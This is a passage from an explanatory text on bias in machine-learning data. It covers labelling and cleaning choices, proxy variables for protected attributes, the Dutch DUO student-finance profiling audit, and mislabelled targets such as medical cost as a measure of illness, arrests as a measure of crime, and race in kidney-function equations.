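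After labelling comes cleaning, when analysts correct or delete records that they can't use. This can remove a large part of the data. Le Quy and colleagues report that cleaning reduced a set of US hospital records on diabetes from 101,766 rows to 45,715, and one on students in England from 32,593 to 21,562. Whether this matters depends on whose records are removed. Suppose the lender deletes every application with an empty "employer" box. Most of the deleted applicants may be people who do casual work for several employers, and a model trained on the remaining rows will have very little data about them.

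### Why so few of these choices appear in print

Of the 114 publications that Scheuerman and colleagues analysed, 63 described datasets with human labellers. Only five of the 63 gave the labellers' demographics, and only four mentioned whether they were paid. Equipment got much more attention. For example, the makers of one face dataset reported using 15 cameras and 18 flashes connected to a set of Linux computers.

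Scheuerman and colleagues concluded that the field prizes efficiency over care, universal coverage over attention to context, impartiality over openness about one's own position, and work on models over work on data. They based this partly on what teams did not report, and a team that does not mention pay may still have paid well. One author also did most of the study's coding, without a formal measure of agreement. The study's counts are more reliable than these conclusions, and they show that a reader usually could not find out who had labelled the pictures.

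Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked more broadly at what researchers present as good work. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008–09 and 2018–19, marked up more than 3,500 sentences for what the writers treated as desirable, and found 59 values. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, while none mentioned autonomy or justice. Sixty-eight per cent did not mention a need in society, and 98 per cent did not mention any possible negative effect.

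Birhane and colleagues argue that researchers build social choices into performance, even though it looks like a purely technical value. Researchers usually measure it as the average over all predictions, with equal weight for each. Suppose 95 per cent of the lender's past borrowers are white, and a model is right about 92 per cent of them but only 60 per cent of everyone else. Its overall score is just over 90 per cent, which hides how badly it does for the minority. A researcher could instead weight the two groups equally, which would give 76 per cent, and the data don't determine which score is right.

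The annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper expressed, but they agreed well on the overall ranking. Highly cited papers may not be typical, but they do show what researchers thought reviewers would accept, and information about data collection was evidently not a priority.

### Has practice changed?

These studies describe past practice. Half of the datasets that Scheuerman and colleagues examined date from 2011 or earlier, and none is newer than 2020. NeurIPS has since created a separate track for papers about datasets, which at least gives researchers a reason to write about this work. Much recent training data also comes from automatically filtered web pages, so choosing a filter now partly replaces choosing individual records.

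Jiang, August and colleagues extended Birhane and colleagues' approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025). They looked for ten values, one of which combines fairness, bias, privacy and ethics, and found that seven became more common in AI-related fields. This is weak evidence about datasets because abstracts show what researchers advertise, and because the study detected values with word lists, a method that Birhane and colleagues had found to favour values that are easy to spot.

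Jiang and colleagues' own paper is a better sign that the field is changing. They attached a datasheet, a document that answers set questions about how they made their data. In it, they state that two of them did the labelling, that the labels reflect their subjective assessments, and that nobody should use the data to decide which papers to accept. Most of the older vision datasets came with less information than this. But Jiang and colleagues' dataset is small and is only one example, from researchers already interested in values. To find out whether the field has changed, someone would have to repeat Scheuerman and colleagues' count on datasets made since 2020.

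### Is this only bad practice?

A defender of neutral data could accept all of this and blame careless people. Competent makers would not have copied slurs into ImageNet or picked 63 per cent without evidence. They would pay their labellers, record what they did and publish the Black share of each town as a plain number. On this view, the scandals show that some datasets are bad but not that neutral data is impossible, just as a miscalibrated thermometer does not show that temperature is subjective.

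Much of this is right. All of those repairs are possible, and some would make the data more accurate. Slurs in a dataset are not inevitable just because people made it.

But the repairs also require decisions. To remove offensive categories from ImageNet, somebody had to decide which ones were offensive. A plain column for the Black share would be more accurate than *B*, but someone would still have to decide whether it belongs in the table, and the answer is different for an economist studying pollution than for a company setting prices. The failed attempt to rebuild ImageNet is harder for the defender to explain away, because reasonable people chose different thresholds for agreement and got different data without any obvious carelessness.

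Not all such choices are moral or political. Whether three workers or four must agree that a picture shows a teapot probably harms nobody, and neither does the thermometer maker's choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A choice matters for fairness when the alternatives would treat groups of people differently, as with the lender's empty "employer" box. Careful makers can record entries accurately under the definitions they chose, but care alone cannot make the data value-free, because they still have to decide whose needs the definitions should serve.

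## How can a harmless-looking column stand in for a protected attribute?

Even if a lender's table has no race column, an applicant's race can often be guessed from the other columns. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, popularised the term "redundant encoding" for this. Because other columns also contain information about group membership, a lender that deletes the race column doesn't remove all of that information.

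Unawareness, the practice of leaving the protected attribute out of the data, fails because other columns can encode it. A training algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its errors, and nothing in that process excludes columns that encode race. If borrowers from one group defaulted more often in the past, a column that helps to tell the groups apart may also help to predict default, and the algorithm will then give it weight, even if nobody intends or notices this.

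The US Department of Housing and Urban Development once proposed to shield some housing algorithms from claims of disparate impact, the nearest US term for indirect discrimination. To qualify, an algorithm had to use neither protected attributes nor close proxies for them. The department dropped the language about algorithms from its final rule. Xiang (2022) objects that removing protected attributes and their close proxies does little to ensure that an algorithm is unbiased. Another difficulty is that someone has to recognise a close proxy before removing it.

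### One revealing column, or several together

Surnames often reveal a lot by themselves, but other columns do so only in combination. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, imagine a company discovering that 90 per cent of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. Few people would suspect this from the column headings.

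In the extreme case, two columns reveal a protected attribute only when combined. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. In group B, 50 people rent north of the river and 50 own homes south of it. In group A, 50 own homes north of the river and 50 rent south of it. Group B makes up half of the northerners and half of the renters, so neither column alone helps predict an applicant's group. Together, the columns identify every applicant's group exactly, but an auditor who tested them one at a time would miss this.

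Proxies probably arise more often from many columns that are each weakly related to the protected attribute but together predict it well. Suppose a dataset has a set of yes-or-no columns, each true for 60 per cent of group B and 40 per cent of group A, and unrelated to one another within each group. If the groups are the same size, someone who guesses a person's group from a single column will be right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses "B" whenever most of the answers are yes will be right about 85 per cent of the time with 25 columns, and about 98 per cent of the time with 101.

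Columns in real datasets carry overlapping information, so each added column reveals less about a protected attribute than it would if the columns were independent. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested this on the health records of 5.2 million US patients. They first predicted each patient's race from name and address, then added more than 1,000 features, including insurance plans, allergies, diagnoses and medical procedures. The extra features helped very little, and the predictions still contained many errors. Bigger datasets therefore don't always encode race more fully, though names and addresses had already revealed a good deal here.

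Cheng and colleagues also cite research on Boston mortgage applications, in which the usual inputs for pricing credit predicted race better than postcodes did. A lender that deleted only the postcode column could therefore leave the stronger proxy in place.

### How history made postcodes informative

American postcodes reveal race largely because lenders, landlords and governments kept Black families out of many neighbourhoods. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, mapped more than 200 cities, grading neighbourhoods by lending risk and colouring the lowest grade red. Appraisers counted Black residents against a neighbourhood. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, also treated Black and mixed neighbourhoods as bad risks, and many private lenders avoided them. People later called this practice "redlining". Historians disagree about how much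 effect the maps themselves had, since these neighbourhoods were already segregated and often poor.

Congress banned racial discrimination in housing and mortgage lending in 1968, but many neighbourhoods stayed segregated. Families who had been unable to buy homes also had less wealth to pass on to their children. An address can therefore indicate both race and savings, and people with few savings are more likely to miss payments when they lose a job. Lenders who practised redlining knew who lived in the areas they avoided. A model trained on recent loans can give the same areas worse scores without that information if their residents defaulted more often.

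### A worked example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 300 in group B and 700 in group A. If 240 applicants from group B and 70 from group A live in district N, then 77.4 per cent of the district's applicants are in group B. Among the 690 applicants who live elsewhere, 8.7 per cent are in group B.

The recorded default rate is 20 per cent for group B and 10 per cent for group A, wherever they live, so the district itself makes no difference to anyone's risk. The lender trains a model whose only input is district. The best the model can do is predict the average default rate for each area. In district N, 48 members of group B and 7 of group A default, which is 55 out of 310, or 17.7 per cent. Elsewhere, 12 members of group B and 63 of group A default, which is 75 out of 690, or 10.9 per cent.

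The model therefore adds 6.9 percentage points to an applicant's predicted risk for living in district N. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the lender did include group, the correct formula would be

default risk = 0.10 + 0.10 × *B* + 0 × *N*

where *B* is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, and *N* is 1 for residents of district N and 0 for everyone else. When the lender omits *B*, the weight on *N* becomes the district's own effect plus the effect of group multiplied by the difference in group B's share between the two areas:

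0 + 0.10 × (0.774 − 0.087) = 0.069

The gap thus depends on two factors. If both groups defaulted at the same rate, the 0.10 would become zero and the model would make the same prediction everywhere, even though district would still predict group just as well. If group B made up the same share of applicants in both areas, the bracket would be zero.

The model's predictions are right on average in each area but wrong for every group within it:

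| Applicants | Number | Recorded default rate | Predicted risk | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B in district N | 240 | 20% | 17.7% | −2.3 |
| Group A in district N | 70 | 10% | 17.7% | +7.7 |
| Group B elsewhere | 60 | 20% | 10.9% | −9.1 |
| Group A elsewhere | 630 | 10% | 10.9% | +0.9 |

The 70 members of group A in district N are harmed most, because the model assigns them much of the extra risk recorded for their neighbours. The 60 members of group B who live elsewhere benefit most. Proxies commonly also affect people outside the protected group who share the trait, and miss members of the group who don't.

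Whether these errors matter depends on the lender's cut-off. The lender approves everyone at a cut-off of 25 per cent and refuses everyone at 10 per cent. At 15 per cent, it refuses everyone in district N and nobody else, which means it refuses 80 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A. Of the 310 people it refuses, 255 would have repaid.

The district column affects the decisions only because it carries information about group, so the lender can't accurately claim to treat people without regard to group. That holds even though group B's average risk really is higher in this example, and a model with a group column would refuse all of group B at the same cut-off. In practice, the higher default rate would have causes such as low savings or insecure jobs, and a lender that measured those directly might find that district added nothing to its predictions. The recorded defaults could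 also be wrong.

### How strong is a proxy?

Proxy strength, or sAUC, measures how well the other variables together predict the protected attribute. An analyst trains a model to predict group membership from those variables. Proxy strength is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen member of group B a higher score than a randomly chosen member of group A, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the model ranks every member of group B above every member of group A.

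In the lending example, district is the only variable. The chance that the person from group B lives in district N and the person from group A does not is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The chance that they tie, because both live in N or both live outside it, is (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9), or 0.26. A tie counts as half, so the proxy strength of district is 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85. A shortcut for any yes-or-no column is to average the share of group B that has the trait and the share of group A that lacks it.

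Group sizes change a proxy's effect on predictions but not its strength. If group B had only 30 members, 24 of them in district N, the proxy strength would still be 0.85. But group B would make up about a quarter of the applicants in district N, and the gap in predicted risk would shrink from 6.9 points to about 2.5.

No single number can show that a column is acceptable. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, says there is no obvious way to decide how strongly a column must correlate with a protected attribute before it is worrying, or when a column is relevant enough to justify using it despite a strong correlation. Tests that flag proxies can help people decide where to look, but people still have to make these judgements.

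### Deliberate and accidental proxies

People can also choose a proxy on purpose. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe "masking", in which a company that wants to reject applicants of a certain ethnicity finds a postcode where many of them live and rejects applicants from there. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) also separate intentional from unwitting proxy discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius summarises a list by Barocas and Selbst that includes proxies among five ways a system can discriminate without anyone intending it, and treats deliberate misuse as a separate problem.

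A refused applicant can't tell whether a lender is using a proxy to predict default or to avoid a protected group. In the worked example, a lender with a cut-off of 15 per cent and a lender that wants to avoid group B could both refuse the same 310 people. If defaults in district N fell to the level elsewhere, the first lender would have no more use for the column, while the second would want to keep it. But as long as the proxy predicts default, a lender that uses it for masking can defend it as accurate.

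An odd criterion isn't necessarily a proxy for anything protected. Some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's apartment number included a letter, as in 4A. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use this example to argue that a rule can be unfair even if it has no connection with ethnicity or sex.

### The Dutch student-finance checks

Proxy discrimination doesn't require machine learning either. The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claimed it while still living at home, so DUO sent inspectors to check. After pilots that began in 2009, DUO used a simple scoring formula from 2012 to June 2023 to help decide whom to visit. The formula scored more than 350,000 students, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

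The formula had no column for ethnicity or migration background. It used three criteria:

- **Type of education:** vocational students scored higher than students in higher professional education, who scored higher than university students.
- **Age:** younger students scored higher.
- **Distance:** students whose registered address was close to their parents' address scored higher.

DUO divided each criterion into bands and weighted each band. Each student got a total between 0 and 180, which put them in one of six categories. A score of 60 or more meant "high" or "very high" risk. Students with an unknown distance, usually because DUO had no address for their parents, scored 0 and went into an "unknown" category. Staff then worked down each region's list from the highest score and chose whom to investigate, following written instructions.

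Each criterion has an innocent rationale. For example, a student who rents a room two streets from home has less reason to move out than one who studies 100 kilometres away. According to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024), a report that DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, the criteria had been public since 2012. The auditors found no sign that parliament, the ministry, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO that the criteria might be biased. In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether the formula discriminated directly and concluded that it did not, but it apparently never examined indirect discrimination.

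In 2023 journalists reported that lawyers had represented 376 students whom DUO accused of misuse, and that 367 of them had a migration background. This was alarming but weak evidence, because students who hire lawyers may not be typical of all those accused. DUO had no data on students' origins, so Statistics Netherlands supplied figures for groups of students, without identifying individuals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analysed these figures.

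### What the audits found

Of the 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014, 22 per cent had a non-European migration background, meaning they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe. These students were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check, and 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse.

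Type of education and distance from parents were the main proxies. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3 per cent of those on the lowest vocational courses but 13.2 per cent of those at university. They made up more than 42 per cent of students who lived within a kilometre of their parents, but 11.1 per cent of those who lived at least 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset the disparity, because students over 25 were more likely to have a non-European background and the formula gave older students lower scores.

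Combining criteria sometimes revealed differences that a single criterion did not. Among students aged 22 or under, the share with a non-European background barely changed with age alone, but it varied greatly when age was combined with distance from their parents. On the lowest vocational courses, by contrast, distance made little difference. The share was 57.5 per cent among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 53.5 per cent among those who lived furthest away.

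According to the audit's figures, about 28 per cent of students with a non-European background got a high-risk score, against 14 per cent of everyone else. As a yes-or-no column, the high-risk label therefore has a proxy strength of only about 0.57, barely better than chance. An auditor who looked only at proxy strength could easily have dismissed the label, even though students with a non-European background received it at twice the rate of other students.

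The larger disparity came from the manual stage. Among students with high-risk scores, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select one with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. The auditors found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials, but they did not establish what caused the disparity. The instructions are a plausible explanation, because they excluded student houses from visits and directed attention to students who were registered with relatives or lived near their parents. A student who lodged with an aunt near their parents' home would fit this description without breaking any rule.

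Distance therefore counted twice. Students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

In 2019, by contrast, students with a non-European background got high-risk scores 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin, but staff still selected them 3.6 times as often. A 2015 reform had ended the grant for new university students, so most recipients were now in vocational education, and the education criterion probably separated the groups less. Many students born outside Europe also fell into the "unknown" category. Children of non-European migrants were still over-represented in the high-risk categories, even though students with a non-European background as a whole were not.

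### Were the checks accurate?

More than a third of the students DUO selected were misusing the grant, against less than 4 per cent in random samples, so DUO could argue that its method worked. But random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017 consistently supported only the distance criterion, and only for some distances. Type of education was related to misuse in the first sample but not in the second, and the auditors found too little evidence for age. Larger samples might have changed this, but DUO was giving vocational students higher scores without reliable evidence that they misused the grant more often.

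Among all grant recipients, visited or not, students with a non-European background were three times as likely as others to get a visit that found nothing, because DUO visited this group so often. Individual visits to these students were more likely to find misuse than visits to other students. By the audit's figures, roughly 60 per cent of them did so in 2014, against about 17 per cent of visits to everyone else.

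This doesn't show that misuse was more common in the group as a whole. The visited students were not a random sample, and the auditors could not test whether the visits themselves were biased. They describe a "magnifying-glass effect", in which an agency finds more misuse where it looks more often. The random samples were too small to determine how common misuse was in each group.

### Apology, refunds and compensation

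DUO stopped using the formula in June 2023 and began choosing students at random. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) goes further and describes the profiling as discrimination based on race and socio-economic status. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, the education minister noted that type of education is not itself a protected ground under the Dutch equal treatment act. It fell under the law on indirect discrimination because of its connection with migration background.

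In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and every demand for repayment that had resulted from the risk-based checks since 2012, because DUO had obtained the evidence unlawfully. About 10,000 students were affected, and refunds began in September 2025. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter from the education minister to parliament in April 2026, accepts that the state is also liable for the harm its decisions caused. It sets out separate offers:

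- About 12,000 students who had a visit but no penalty will be offered €500.
- About 10,000 students who had a penalty will be offered €2,000 plus interest, on top of their refund. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, but then lose the standard offer and may end up with less.
- Up to 4,000 students visited during the pilots must contact DUO themselves, because it has no accurate list of them. Their offers depend on whether they had a penalty.

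The ministry expects this compensation to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. Some of the money will go to students who really were living with their parents. The minister accepts this because the evidence against them was also unlawful. Two weeks later, Boomsma (2026) questioned the planned €2,000 payments in a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Boomsma*.

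DUO is preparing a new procedure, which it hopes to introduce during the 2026–27 academic year. In a pilot, it asked randomly chosen students for written proof of where they lived, such as a rental contract, and it plans to keep home visits for cases that such proof cannot settle. It is also working on a new risk model but, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering OCW 2026* (2026), still lacks enough clean, reliable data on past checks to validate one. Removing the three old criteria would not solve this problem, because the records from the old system mostly show misuse where DUO chose to look for it.

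## What happens when the outcome being predicted is itself a stand-in?

Even if DUO corrected every entry in its records of past checks, it still would not know which students misuse the grant. Someone has to ask whether the misuse DUO found is a good measure of actual misuse, and social scientists have long had methods for questions like this.

### Correct records of the wrong thing

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists need these methods too. Anyone who measures a construct, such as need or risk, has to assume that it is connected to something they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach think many of the harms researchers blame on biased algorithms come from untested assumptions of this kind.

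One example is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived during a month-long period, which began when the person submitted the claim. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in one period. The system would then treat £2,000 as one month's wage and cut the benefit. The payment records were accurate, but their sum was a bad measure of monthly pay.

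Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability from validity. A reliable measure gives the same result when repeated if nothing has changed. A formula that rated New York teachers by their pupils' test scores gave one experienced teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so it was probably unreliable. But a reliable measure can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy.

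Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. For a lender that measures creditworthiness by past defaults, they might lead to these questions:

| Aspect | Question for the lender |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the borrowers? |
| Content validity | Do defaults cover everything that "creditworthy" means, and nothing else, such as bad luck? |
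| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other measures that somebody has already validated? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores follow something that should be irrelevant, such as which branch handled the loan? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that the lender did not use, such as paying rent on time? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they fit well-supported theories about who repays? |
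| Consequential validity | What happens to people when the lender acts on the scores? |

Computer scientists usually test a model by checking whether it predicts the recorded labels of people who weren't in its training data. Researchers can't answer any of the seven questions this way, because this method starts from the assumption that the label is valid. The answers to the questions can't be scored as pass or fail either, since Jacobs and Wallach describe validity as a matter of degree, which people have to argue for with evidence.

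### Medical cost as a measure of illness

Many US health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so software helps choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, with records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Outside researchers can rarely see how such systems work, but this team had the inputs, the predictions, the label and data on the patients' later health.

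The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need. The algorithm estimated need by predicting each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 per cent as candidates for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

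The scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked them only against cost would have found little wrong. Among patients with a median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients, however, were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

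The reason is that spending differed between equally sick patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Even among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on other causes. Poorer patients may struggle to get transport, childcare or time off work, Black patients trust the health system less on average, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. The study did not measure how much each cause contributed.

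Suppose a patient skips a specialist appointment because she can't leave work. Her insurer correctly records a low cost, and the algorithm learns to predict low costs for patients like her and gives them low scores. More accurate cost predictions would not solve this, because as long as Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, an algorithm that predicts costs correctly for both groups will underestimate how ill the Black patients are.

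To estimate the size of the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected rule. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients selected automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

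The 46.5 per cent figure shows how large the health gap was, but a repaired algorithm would probably not reach it. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which software can only predict. It also replaced only white patients with Black ones, so a very ill white patient below the cut-off never got a place.

Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those selected, so a compliance officer who compared selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with a different measure of need.

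### What changed with a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, again without race, and changed only the label. The table shows who scored in the top 3 per cent on each model, and what share of the whole group's costs and chronic conditions those patients accounted for.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
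|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. Those patients also accounted for about a quarter less of the costs and 40 per cent more of the illness. Whether cost or illness matters more depends on what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since one aim was to save money. But they cite evidence that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce spending overall, which counts in favour of a health label.

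Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9 per cent.

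The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, without requiring a new statistical method.

Recorded chronic conditions are also a target proxy, since patients usually need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients are more likely to have undiagnosed conditions, the true gap was larger than the study found.

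### Arrests as a measure of crime

US courts use COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. According to Jacobs and Wallach, its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Like the parole board's reconviction data, arrest records miss some offenders and include some innocent people.

Suppose 10 per cent of the people released in each of two districts commit another crime. If police arrest half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other, the records will show rearrest rates of 5 and 2.5 per cent. A model that learned these rates perfectly would score people in the first district as twice as risky, even though the arrest records are accurate.

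In 2016 journalists found that COMPAS wrongly gave high scores to Black defendants more often than to white ones. Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both calculations counted arrests as reoffending, so neither could show whether arrests are a poor measure of it. Comparing COMPAS with another tool that predicts arrests would not show this either.

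Jacobs and Wallach conclude that a tool based on arrests can only make racist policing worse. That may be too strong, because the size of the error depends on how far arrests differ from actual offending. But no one can measure that difference from arrest data, and courts have no equivalent of the blood tests that exposed the problem with using medical costs to measure health.

### Race as a stand-in for biology

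For almost two decades, a common calculation of kidney function used race to stand in for something nobody had measured. Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly the amount of fluid the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly means giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

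Creatinine also depends on other things, such as muscle mass. Earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. The standard equations therefore raised the estimate for every patient classed as Black, by about 16 to 18 per cent, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*. Critics said this adjustment affected access to care and transplants. *Reassessing the inclusion of race in diagnosing kidney diseases* (2021) also reports the reply from the adjustment's defenders, who said that race captured real influences on creatinine and that removing it could create other disparities.

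In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), Inker, Eneanya and colleagues tested the alternatives on 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A plus sign means the equation made the kidneys look healthier than they were.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants |
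|---|---|---|
| Old equation, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Old equation, race adjustment deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| New equation, fitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Both equations without race widened the gap in error between the groups, from 3.2 to 7.6. The old equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, whereas the new one makes them look less healthy than they are, which is more likely to lead to early treatment but also to unnecessary diagnoses.

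In September 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended the new equation, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021). The US transplant network then banned kidney function calculations that use race. An overestimate of kidney function could delay the date from which a Black patient's waiting time counted, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*. Since January 2023, transplant centres have had to restore the lost time. Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025, and that transplants among Black candidates rose in the short term by 5.3 per 1,000 listings.

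A better solution is to also measure cystatin C, a blood protein that indicates how well the kidneys filter and whose relationship to GFR differs much less by race. Inker and colleagues found that new equations using both creatinine and cystatin C, without race, were more accurate than those using creatinine alone and had smaller gaps between the groups. They also varied the weight of Black participants in the data used to fit the new equations from 0 to 100 per cent, which moved error from one group to the other but did not change the gap between them.

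The division into Black and non-Black was crude. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites preliminary evidence that the old equation substantially overestimated kidney function in Indians. Practice still differs between countries. According to the review *Cystatin C*, the European federation of clinical laboratories continues to support the old equation without its adjustment for Black patients. In Inker and colleagues' data, that version had the largest error for Black participants.

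### Corrupting labels on purpose

These cases don't show how much a bad label matters compared with other faults, such as having too few people from one group. Ceccon and colleagues investigated this by adding faults to data. They used seven public datasets, five tables and two collections of medical images. One table, Adult, contains US census records from 1994, which researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000. The team tested it once for gender and once for marital status, which made eight settings across the seven datasets. The models never received the protected attribute as an input.

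In one experiment, the researchers removed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they kept everyone but took the members of that group with a favourable label, such as a high income, and switched 20, 80 or 100 per cent of them to the unfavourable one. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

The effect was measured as the gap in true positive rates, which is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. For the Adult dataset, the true positive rate is the share of high-income people whom the model predicts to have high incomes. The table lists the settings by proxy strength, which runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect ranking.

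| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength | Gap, original data | Gap, group removed | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
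| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (US employment), ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing people from the data usually made little difference. In the Adult dataset, the gender gap barely changed when 80 per cent of the women were removed. It rose from 0.08 to 0.21 only when all of them were removed. Flipping the labels of 20 per cent of the high-earning women had the same effect. In COMPAS and Folktables, where the proxies were weakest, flipping labels produced no statistically significant change even at 100 per cent.

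### Why strong proxies make label errors worse

Suppose a lender has 100 past borrowers from group A and 100 from group B, all with the same income. Seventy borrowers in each group repaid, but the records wrongly show 30 of group B's repayments as defaults. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50 per cent.

If no column helps to tell the groups apart, the model predicts a 55 per cent chance of repayment for everyone, because the data record 110 repayments among 200 similar people. The lender approves them all. If other columns identify the groups perfectly, the model predicts the recorded repayment rate for each group, which is 70 per cent for group A and 40 per cent for group B. The errors in the data lower the prediction for group B, so the lender refuses similar applicants from that group, although 70 per cent of them would repay.

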